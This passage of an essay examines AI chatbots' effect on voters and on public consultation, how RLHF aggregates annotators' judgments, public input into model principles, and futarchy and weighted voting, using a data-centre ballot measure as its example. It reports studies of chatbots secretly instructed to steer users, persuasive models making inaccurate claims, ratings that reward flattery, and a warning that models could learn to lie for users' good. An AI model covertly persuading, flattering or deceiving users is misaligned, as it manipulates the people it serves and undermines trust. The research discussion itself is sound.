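Voting intentions changed as well. Canadians who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the chatbot supporting his opponent. Political advertising has a smaller effect, shifting vote choices by less than one point according to the estimate that Vargiu and Nai (2025) consider realistic in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. About a third of the effect in the US experiment remained after a month.

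The experiment most like a vote on data centres concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Scientific American noted that it had only about 500 participants but produced the largest shift, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* puts at roughly 10 to 14 points. People usually have weaker opinions about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, which may be why their views shifted more.

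The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), examined what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. A model's size mattered less than its later training. Ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training added about 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but that OpenAI had trained differently in the later stages, were 3.5 points apart. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

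Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every advantage they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. But about 30 percent of the checkable claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across the study. A persuasive model may therefore misinform people, and there is no reason to expect AI to give influence mainly to people who have become better judges.

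The persuasive advantage won't necessarily go to the rich either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies by a small open model, the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to that of the older GPT-4o. A local campaign with modest funds could do something similar, though it would still have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

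Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI led people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The effects on attitudes didn't predict the effects on behaviour, so a 10-point shift on an opinion scale is a poor guide to how many votes will change.

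### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in these studies talked about politics because researchers paid them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it.

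For the next eight weeks, one group had a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others had an unmodified version. At the end, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If a payment of $1,500 a month had been on the ballot, the secret persuasion would have changed about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation about 21 percent. The estimate for secret persuasion was too imprecise to rule out no change.

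The secret campaign failed to reach many of its targets and did little to persuade those it reached. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40 percent of the group never saw basic income mentioned. Being in the group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. The actual effect was about a fifth of that. Limited reach therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and the weaker message explains the remaining factor of about five.

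The message was weak partly because it was short. A typical secret attempt included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the message's effect may also have faded before the final survey, since the estimated effect was larger (0.099) among people whose last natural opening came within a day of the survey. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

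The models could persuade people. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to praise it, the participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations.

The experiment is reassuring about persuasion that users haven't asked for. It is less informative about a resident who asks a chatbot what to think of Question 1, because she starts the long conversation herself. Such conversations are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026 in which elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01 percent. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports that people seek information from Claude rather than recommendations, and seek more information near elections.

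Suppose 15 percent of voters consult a chatbot about a measure, every chatbot pushes the same way, and each conversation is as effective as the open one in the experiment. The result would then move by 0.15 × 21, or about three points, which is a rough upper limit. That shift would have been far too small to reverse the vote on Question 1, but it could decide a close vote.

### Advisers whose makers have a stake

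The companies that make popular chatbots already have an audience of voters, whereas a campaign has to find one. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This was so crude that users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues' participants noticed even a restrained attempt to steer them. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tries to steer its users therefore risks losing some of them.

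That risk is smaller when the slant comes from leaving things out. On Question 1, a chatbot could have repeated the supporters' water figure without the opponents' reply, and a resident would have had no false statement to catch. None of these experiments tested whether chatbots' answers favour their makers' interest in data centres.

On other questions the companies and their investors disagree. *Anthropic Puts $20M Behind Pro-Regulation Political Group for 2026 Midterms* reports that Anthropic gave the money to an organisation that planned to back 30 to 50 candidates. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supports an opposing group, Leading the Future. A voter who wants advice on AI regulation can reduce the problem by asking chatbots whose makers are on different sides, but this doesn't help with questions about data centres, where all the makers have much the same interest.

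Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measures political bias in Claude and tries to make its answers accurate and balanced. But a test for balance between left and right could miss a bias towards the AI industry. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, which are possible because any attempt to persuade has to appear in what the chatbot writes. A town clerk could put the same twenty questions about a ballot measure to the leading chatbots every week and publish the answers. This would expose a sudden change in the answers, but not a bias that had been there from the start.

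### Responses and their costs

Giving AI-assisted votes extra weight would make the inequality worse by adding formal power to the influence AI users already have. Based on the Census figures, it would give voters from the richest households about 26 percent more votes each than voters from the poorest. If only votes assisted by paid models got the extra weight, two or three households in a hundred would qualify. The people with extra votes could then help decide whether the town should pay for other people's access to AI.

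Giving assisted votes less weight has some mathematical support, since a hundred people who copy one adviser supply only one independent judgment. But officials can't tell a resident who copied an answer from one who checked it, and the rule would penalise both, along with anyone who used a chatbot only to translate the pamphlet. Nobody could enforce it on people who fill in their ballots at home, so the penalty would fall on those honest enough to admit using AI.

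Free access to a good adviser is more promising. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone is entitled to an adequate agent, even if some people have better ones or more of them. They leave open whether governments should provide the agent or subsidise private services.

A guaranteed minimum works well for advice, because a resident's understanding of a water figure doesn't depend on how good her neighbour's model is. It works less well when agents compete. Haiku was a competent agent in Anthropic's market, but when Opus was the seller, the average price was $24.18 if the buyer was Haiku and $18.63 if the buyer was also Opus. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions a proposal to give agents credentials so they could choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. A city could ask for this in lease negotiations, but a developer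 with a better agent would have little reason to agree.

One month of $20 subscriptions for 5,000 households would cost $100,000. A purpose-built tool could be much cheaper. Villaplana and Malý (2026), in *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, describe a free, open-source set of prompts that helps voters compare candidates using public information. The larger risk is that a whole town might rely on one adviser and repeat its mistakes. Sharp and colleagues add that a single provider could lock the government in and weaken competition. Letting residents choose among several models would do more to reduce lock-in and protect competition than to prevent shared mistakes, because different models make many of the same errors. A public adviser may also have a stake in the outcome. On Question 1, it would have belonged to a city that stood to collect the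 rent.

Limits on automated submissions would protect consultations in particular. If 300 residents write to oppose a project and one supporter uses AI agents to send 3,000 letters in favour, 91 percent of the letters support it. A limit of one submission per verified resident would prevent this, although identity checks may discourage people who are afraid of their employer or landlord. Banning AI help with the writing would be a mistake, because it would silence people who struggle with official English and officials would have trouble detecting violations. Even with a limit, a campaign could use chatbots to persuade 3,000 real residents to sign its letters, and the petition experiments suggest that some would sign.

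Vargiu and Nai expect future rules to limit political outreach and require disclosure of when people are talking to an AI and what companies train their models to do. These rules would cost little, but a label may not protect anyone. Participants in both of the 2025 persuasion studies changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Telling people about the maker's interests might do more, since Velez and colleagues cite research in which models were less persuasive when people thought they were politically biased. Before answering a question about data centres, a chatbot could state that its maker needs them. But the same statement would apply to nearly every leading chatbot, so it wouldn't help a resident choose between them, and it might lead her to dismiss accurate figures along with slanted ones.

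## Whose feedback counts when AI models are trained

A company that trains AI models can reweight its annotators' judgments much more easily than a town can reweight votes, and the annotators may never find out. The standard training method already weights these judgments unequally, often without anyone choosing the weights.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Most companies use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks which of two she prefers. The company uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, its reward. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers with high rewards.

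The Bradley–Terry formula connects the rewards to the annotators' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers,

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards imply an even split. If A leads by 1, the formula predicts that 73 percent of annotators prefer A, and if A leads by 2, 88 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it adds a penalty of

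ln(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))),

which is close to zero when the chosen answer already has a much higher reward, and large when it has a much lower one. If there are only two answers, the total penalty is smallest when A's lead equals ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B).

The last step raises the language model's average reward, but penalises it for moving far from its earlier behaviour. Under ideal conditions, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

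old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β sets how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators prefer A to B, and that the model used to give each answer half the time. With β at 1, it will now give A 70 percent of the time. With β at 5, it will give A 98.6 percent of the time, so a moderate majority among annotators can become nearly uniform behaviour towards users.

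### The voting rule inside the training method

With three or more answers, the reward model has to turn the comparisons into a single ranking. Halpern and colleagues prove that the model ranks answers by their Borda scores, as a voting rule called the Borda count does. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

The proof starts from the minimum of the total penalty, where a tiny change to one answer's reward doesn't change the penalty. This requires the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, to equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are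 trained on few comparisons and must estimate rewards for answers nobody has rated, so they follow the Borda count only roughly.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three replies to the question "Should my town allow data centres?" Reply A argues for Yes, B sets out both sides, and C argues for No. Fifty-five annotators like A best, then B, then C. The other 45 like B best, then C, then A. A majority prefers A to each of the other replies. But B has a higher average win rate, 72.5 percent to A's 55 percent, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore puts B first.

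That seems a reasonable result for a contested question, since nobody ranks B last. It would be a poor result if A were the correct answer and B merely a statement that opinions differ. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options.

A small change in procedure can reverse the ranking. Before training, many developers keep only the majority verdict from each comparison and treat the size of the majority as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first.

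The choice of candidate answers also affects the result. If the language model writes nine slightly different versions of A, and annotators are evenly split between those versions, each version has an average win rate of 51 percent and B's falls to 50.5 percent. A's position moves ahead of B's although no annotator has changed her mind. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the model that writes the candidates can influence the outcome even if it doesn't judge any of them.

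Only people hired as annotators have any weight, and how much they have depends on how much work each of them does. If ten annotators make 1,000 comparisons each and ninety make 50 each, the ten supply 69 percent of the data. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) correct for this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* by dividing each person's contribution by the number of comparisons that person made, a principle they call "one person, one voice". Under that rule, the ten would have 10 percent of the weight.

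### Disagreement as error and as a difference of values

Whether a company should weight annotators equally depends on why they disagree. If there is a correct answer and some annotators miss it more often than others, the company can improve the reward model by giving more weight to the reliable ones. If annotators disagree because their values differ, nobody has made an error, and a reliability score only measures how common a person's values are. Standard RLHF treats all disagreement as noise around one shared standard.

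Reliability methods usually have no answer key, so they estimate each person's reliability from how well she agrees with everyone else. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this by adding a trust value, α, for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (r(A) − r(B)))).

If everyone's α is 1, this is the ordinary method. If an annotator's α is zero, training treats her choices as random, so they have no effect on the rewards. If her α is negative, training counts her preference for A as evidence for B.

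Training estimates the rewards and the trust values together. An annotator's trust value tends to rise when she chooses the answer that currently has the higher reward and fall when she chooses the other one, generally by more when the gap between the rewards is bigger. Her trust value therefore depends on how well her choices agree with a ranking that the other annotators have largely determined.

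If we reversed every reward and every trust value, the formula would predict the same choices, so we can't tell from the data which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones, who consistently prefer the worse option. When that assumption held in their synthetic experiments, the method found the correct version about 99 percent of the time. It also beat weighting all annotators equally on four simulated control tasks. Related methods, such as RE-PO, estimate annotators' reliability when training language models.

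The assumption fails when most people share a misconception. Suppose a company employs 70 lay annotators and 30 specialists who check answers with an AI system. On four questions in five, 90 percent of each group choose the better answer. On the remaining questions, which are hard, 90 percent of the specialists but only 20 percent of the lay annotators choose the better answer.

| | Lay annotator | Specialist |
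|---|---|---|
| Really right | 76% | 90% |
| Agrees with the majority | 88% | 74% |

The company hired the specialists for the hard questions, but the majority is nearly always wrong on those, so scoring annotators by agreement with the majority penalizes specialists for being right. If the company weighted annotators by the log-odds of their true accuracy, a specialist would count for 1.9 times as much as a lay annotator, just enough for the better answer to win on a typical hard question. If it used agreement with the majority instead, a specialist would count for about half as much as a lay annotator.

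A set of questions with independently established answers would prevent this, provided some of the questions were hard. Both groups would score equally well if all the questions were easy.

### Seventy lay annotators and thirty specialists

In the simplest case, all 70 lay annotators prefer answer A and all 30 AI-assisted specialists prefer answer B. With equal weights, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(70/30), or 0.85. If the company triples the specialists' weight, B has 90 votes to A's 70 and leads by ln(90/70), or 0.25. B takes the lead once each specialist counts for more than 2.33 lay annotators.

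Suppose first that someone asks whether a person taking the blood thinner warfarin can safely add ibuprofen. Answer A is a warm, confident yes, and answer B is a warning that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. B is correct, so a rule that favours B is better. If the language model initially gave both answers equally often and β is 5, it ends up giving the dangerous answer 98.6 percent of the time with equal weights and 22 percent of the time with triple weights.

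That is a big improvement, but it would not satisfy a pharmacist. A company that knows about the interaction doesn't need a vote and can mark A as wrong. Extra weight is more useful for questions that nobody has checked yet, if the specialists have done well on similar questions with known answers. How they reached their view also matters. If all 30 copied one AI system, their votes amount to one piece of evidence, and the case for tripling them depends on whether that system can be trusted.

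Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that approval is a poor training target for competence, no matter who gives it. One reason is that ratings encourage flattery, even though people say they want accurate answers. Hiring annotators doesn't solve the problem, because people who lack expertise judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length. Training then rewards legal or medical advice that sounds right to them.

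Kazeev and Phan would grade advice by its results. They would score a business plan by whether the business survives and a clinical recommendation by what happens to patients, with the measure fixed in advance. They would test factual accuracy with forecasting scores and similar benchmarks. But they warn that a model trained only on outcomes could learn to lie for people's own good, because a patient who hears a drug's benefits exaggerated may take it more regularly and get better. They therefore rule out dishonesty even when it would produce good results.

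Their argument is convincing for the warfarin question. It suggests that the specialists should mainly find out what happens to patients, rather than outvote the lay annotators. But many results take years to appear, and a company that releases several models a year can't wait for them. In the meantime it will still need judgments from people, some of whom will be better informed than others.

Someone also has to choose which result counts. Kazeev and Phan give the example of educational advice, which a developer could score by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. They base that choice on the user's own goal, and treat a contested goal as a legitimate trade-off between values. That is sensible, but it means grading by results can't settle the questions people disagree about most.

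### The same split on a moral question

Now suppose a woman asks whether to give up her job to look after her father. Answer A advises her to put her family first, and B advises her to protect her independence. The specialists may know more about what care costs and how hard it is to return to work later. Even if both answers included those facts, the 70 and the 30 might still disagree.

Tripling the specialists' weight would then make their values the model's default because of their skill at something else. A reliability method could make an equally serious mistake in the opposite direction. If the specialists took the minority side on many such questions, their trust values could become negative, and the method would count their votes for B as votes for A, turning a 70 to 30 split into an effectively unanimous vote.

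Equal weights don't protect the minority much either. With β at 5, the model would give the specialists' answer 1.4 percent of the time. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward models whose disagreements match those of the annotators. In this example, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight would score A higher, and the rest would score B higher. The company would use each one to train a separate version of the language model. It could then show users a range of answers, let them pick a version, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a small number of reward models is enough for a close match on average, and that the company can drop the most extreme ones without losing much accuracy.

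Random selection seems clearly better than a single winner for the woman and her father. It would be terrible for the warfarin question, because it would tell 70 percent of patients that the combination is safe. A company therefore has to decide which disagreements are about facts before it can choose a rule, and many prompts mix factual disagreements with other kinds.

The arguments for political equality also apply differently to annotators. A citizen with half a vote has less say over laws that bind her, but an annotator whose ratings count for half as much may never use the model. The results mainly affect the model's users, most of whom have no vote in its training. On questions of value, it therefore matters more that annotators as a group resemble those users than that their ratings count equally.

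### Weighting annotators to match the public

To achieve that resemblance, Sana and colleagues tested the method used to select members of citizens' assemblies. They started with 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset that records annotators' preferences and demographic details. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet every quota to within a tenth had 145 people. They then chose one of the possible panels by lottery, with the odds set so that the annotator least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible.

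The "Hard Panel" method trained a model only on the comparisons of the 145 people the lottery selected. The "Soft Panel" method used everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by her probability of selection, so people from under-represented groups counted for more. Both methods divided each person's contribution by her number of comparisons.

To test the results, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Hard Panel version beat the version trained on everyone in 61.8 percent of comparisons, and the Soft Panel version beat it in 52.0 percent.

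The difference between those two figures is odd, because Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective is the average of the Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness caused the improvement, the two should have done about equally well. The Hard Panel's larger gain may come from the particular panel drawn, or from repeated training on a tenth of the data. A shorter training run left the order unchanged, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Soft Panel's two-point gain is the safer estimate of what representative weights achieved.

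The panel also matched Americans only in demographics. Just 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US group, and 27 were from the UK. A religious, married British retiree can fill a quota for religious, married American retirees without sharing their views on guns or health care.

Representative weights can work against competence weights. Suppose AI-assisted specialists make up 30 percent of the annotators but 3 percent of the public, and the company weights both groups to match their shares of the public. A's lead over B then grows from 0.85 to ln(97/3), or 3.5. The larger lead would be defensible for the question about the woman's father but dangerous for the one about warfarin.

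### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies also shape their models with written principles, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the public about these. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI also had a model rank the answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

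OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Spec, postponed others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. It wrote that it was less likely to change its highest-level rules. The participants could therefore influence the Spec, but their views had no formal weight.

In *CoVal*, a follow-up that did use explicit weights, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked the same participants to write and rate criteria for a good answer, such as citing evidence from trials of universal basic income. Their scoring rule multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If average ratings are equal, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated, so each of the 16 has an eighth of the single rater's weight. Nobody else saw the criteria a participant wrote, so the rule gives quite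 a lot of weight to people who added their own.

In a second study, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views among participants. They published the formula and the data, so anyone who dislikes the weights can try others, which is rarely possible with a company's reward model.

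OpenAI has since said it is investing in public feedback mechanisms of this kind. It introduced the latest version of the Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version groups its rules under five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's main experiment, from 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Sana and colleagues later used these rules as their test. Anthropic wanted a representative sample, but it admitted only people who said that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. This filter was a mild competence test that gave zero weight to anyone who failed it. In pilots without it, many participants had been confused and submitted irrelevant statements.

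The votes divided participants into two opinion groups, and a rule needed enough support in both. This protected the smaller group from the larger one, but it also removed the most contested questions. For example, Anthropic dropped a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. About half of the ideas in the resulting document matched those in Anthropic's own. A small model trained on the public's version was as capable and helpful as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a standard test.

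Anthropic sets out Claude's current principles in a constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The company asked people from various fields and traditions for comments while writing it. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports further discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes may inform later versions. These experts in moral thought were not elected or chosen by lot.

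Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* includes far more people than any of these exercises. It presents interviews about people's hopes and fears from 159 countries, but only with Claude users, and an AI system conducted the interviews.

### When the assistant descends from the model

AI systems helped with most of these exercises. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its ranking model interpreted the Spec. Some of the 80 percent agreement may therefore come only from what the model had already learned about what people like. Language models also filtered and merged the criteria in CoVal. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, a model decided which of two answers better fit a principle.

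The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the model being trained, its choice is recorded as hers and used to train the reward model. The reward model then shapes the next version, which annotators consult in the next round.

An error can survive this loop if enough annotators copy the model. Suppose the current model wrongly ranks answer A above answer B, and 70 percent of annotators would choose B if they judged alone. If a share *s* of annotators copy the model and the rest judge for themselves, A receives *s* + 0.3 × (1 − *s*) of the votes, which is a majority when *s* is above about 29 percent. If each new version of the model adopts the majority's answer, the error will then last through any number of versions, even though most annotators would have chosen B on their own.

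Giving AI-assisted annotators extra weight makes this worse. If annotators who copy the model count three times, the error survives once about 12 percent of annotators do so. Weighting people by agreement can have a similar effect, for the same reason that Mulligan's procedure Q came to overrate the followers of one adviser.

An assistant from another company would weaken the loop but not remove it, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Outside evidence can break the loop on a factual question, such as how ibuprofen affects people who take warfarin, because the answer doesn't depend on what any model has learned to prefer. There is no such evidence about whether the woman should leave her job. The company could compare assisted annotators with people who judged alone, but a difference wouldn't show whether the assistant had informed people or only persuaded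 them. Some of those who judged alone may also have learned their views from an earlier chatbot.

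## Using better information while keeping votes equal

A company that trains AI models can give more weight to its more accurate annotators on a question about ibuprofen and count all annotators equally on a question about family duty, provided it can tell questions of fact from questions of value. For a ballot measure, a town could likewise count residents' answers about what they want equally and leave questions of fact to the people with the best record of answering them correctly. AI-assisted residents could then improve the town's information without their values counting for more than anyone else's.

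For example, Boulder City could ask each resident for the smallest yearly gain per household, in lower taxes minus any rise in bills, for which they would accept data centres in the Eldorado Valley. A panel of forecasters, weighted by their past accuracy, would estimate the actual gain. The city would accept the data centres if the estimate was higher than the median answer. If the median was $600 and the estimate was $450, it would reject them. The result is the same as if every resident had believed the panel's estimate and then voted, so residents still decide how much money would make up for the effect on the desert.

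### Betting on the facts

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a betting market in place of the panel. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information. He would change only how it aggregates information, which he thinks it does badly.

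Futarchy can use called-off bets to compare policies. On Question 1, traders would bet on the average household's yearly gain in two markets, one for a Yes and one for a No. Once the city decided, everyone in the market for the rejected option would get their money back. If the prices implied a gain of $400 after a Yes and $100 after a No, the city would allow data centres. But this measure leaves out the loss of the desert. If residents had voted to subtract $350 per household for that loss, the figure for Yes would fall to $50 and the city would refuse, even though the traders' forecasts were the same. The welfare measure in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* can also include actions that people consider good or bad in themselves.

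Under futarchy, no official has to certify who is competent. People with good AI models gain influence by winning bets, while those who overrate their knowledge lose money until they stop betting. Hanson cites orange-juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

But influence on prices also depends on how much money a trader has. A developer who expects a profitable lease could afford to lose a lot pushing up the Yes price. Hanson replies that a distorted price offers a profit to anyone who corrects it. This is less reassuring in a town where few people would trade, and Strnad notes that a prediction market needs enough participants to work. Prices can also mislead without manipulation. If traders expect a Yes only in a year when developers are offering unusually high rents, the Yes price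 will partly reflect the good year rather than the effect of allowing data centres.

Strnad describes a theoretical link between such markets and the log-odds weights. Airiau and colleagues proved that if traders have a particular attitude to money and risk, the market's verdict can come arbitrarily close to that of the best-weighted vote. Real people don't have this attitude, but developers could build AI agents that do. Strnad calls them "Condorcet AI agents" and acknowledges that such a system is still hypothetical. The proof also assumes that traders err independently, which would be hard to achieve with agents built on similar models.

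### Citizens choose the aims

Thomas Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, divides the work between citizens and experts. Citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while legislators, officials and scientists find the means. Christiano bases this role for citizens on his general argument against ranking them, rather than on a claim that they are especially good at choosing aims. He argues that people disagree too much about values to share a public standard of moral expertise.

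Jason Brennan criticises this plan in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017). He compares it to a yacht whose owner picks the destination and whose captain sails there. The owner can see whether he has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but if voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles, they can't easily tell whether the party failed or whether any other party would have done worse. Brennan also doubts that people are competent to judge values, citing Christiano's introductory political philosophy classes, where many students couldn't grasp the most basic issues even though their grades depended on it.

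The example of the students is a weak objection to Christiano, because he needs only the premise that society has no agreed way to rank people's values. The yacht example is a stronger objection. Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to pursue the citizens' aims, whether or not the citizens could tell. He now accepts that citizens need reasonable confidence that experts are doing this. He thinks they can get it from competition between parties and from people who know enough about a subject to warn others when a party relies on bad science.

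In a later article, *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) points out that people rely on doctors and mechanics without understanding all their reasons. He also argues that groups who gained the vote used it effectively, even though surveys find that many voters can't answer basic questions about politics. For example, he cites the historian Gavin Wright's finding that the Voting Rights Act improved the economic fortunes of both Black people and poor white people in the American South.

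AI could help citizens check on experts, for instance by comparing a developer's promised rent with the rent in the signed lease. It would help less with Brennan's question about what would have happened under a different policy. Futarchy doesn't resolve that question, since bets on the rejected option never pay out.

### Sorting the questions in Question 1

Some of the questions behind the Boulder City measure are easy to sort, and others contain both a fact and a value.

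| Question | Kind | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much water would the cooling system use? | Fact | Engineers with data from similar sites |
| How much rent would data centres pay? | Fact | Forecasters with good records |
| How much desert is a lower tax bill worth? | Value | All residents equally |
| What kind of town should this be? | Value | All residents equally |
| Is the risk of higher electricity bills acceptable? | Mixed | Forecasters estimate the risk, residents decide whether to take it |
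| Would the council be strict enough with developers? | Mixed | Past leases show what it enforced, residents decide what is enough |

Questions about risk are hard to split into facts and values because the amount of evidence a decision needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the developer says that its data centre won't strain the water supply. If wrongly believing this would be three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the city should rely on the claim only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be true. A resident who thinks the first mistake would be ten times as bad should want to be about 91 percent sure. An expert who simply reports that the claim is true has used her own values to decide how sure is sure enough, even though her answer looks factual. She should give a probability instead, and residents could vote on the threshold.

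Facts also affect what people want. Brennan argues that voters can't sensibly choose between protecting the environment and economic growth without knowing what they would give up for each. On Question 1, a resident might demand a high price for the valley until she learned that a conservation easement already protects most of it. Whoever tells her this also influences her answer about values. Whoever sorts the questions has influence too, since classifying the acceptable noise level as a technical matter would take that decision away from the residents. The split works best for a few narrow quantities that someone can later check, such as rent per acre.

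### Whether political questions have correct answers

Critics of weighted voting may doubt that a political decision as a whole can be correct. If it can't, nobody has a probability of getting it right to put into the log-odds formula. Most of Strnad's results assume that one option is correct. He calls this a substantial limitation and notes that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the underlying idea as a "controversial philosophical premise".

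Epistemic democrats defend democracy partly by arguing that it tends to find good answers, and jury theorems are the technical core of their case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They can reply that disagreement about an answer doesn't show that none exists. Similarly, Christiano thinks that citizens vote for what they believe is just and debate to understand justice better, which would make little sense if no view of justice were better than another.

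Strnad's more modest reply is that once a group agrees on a clear measure of success, the correct option is the one that does best on that measure. This suits an organisation whose members mainly want its market value to rise. A town would first have to choose its measure, and that choice depends on values. Strnad's reply therefore supports weighted judgments only after residents have agreed on a measure. Christiano's argument for equal power applies to choosing the measure.

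### Casting part of a vote

Voters could also choose how much weight their own votes carry. Strnad studies this in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run largely on computer code and usually decide by a vote of the people who own their digital tokens. Under partial abstention, a voter may cast any fraction of her vote. The rest in effect goes to everyone who takes part, in proportion to the votes they cast.

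If voters err independently, know their own competence and all want the correct answer, partial abstention can produce the best weights without anyone ranking the voters. They agree on a reference number, and each casts a fraction of a vote equal to her log-odds weight divided by that number. On the earlier panel of one engineer at 0.9 and four residents at 0.6, the reference number could be the engineer's weight, 2.197. She would cast a whole vote and each resident would cast 0.405/2.197, or 0.18 of a vote. The panel would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 78.6 percent if everyone cast a full vote. Voters who don't know the highest weight in the group can choose a large reference number such as 20, which would be too low only for someone who made fewer than about two errors in a billion decisions.

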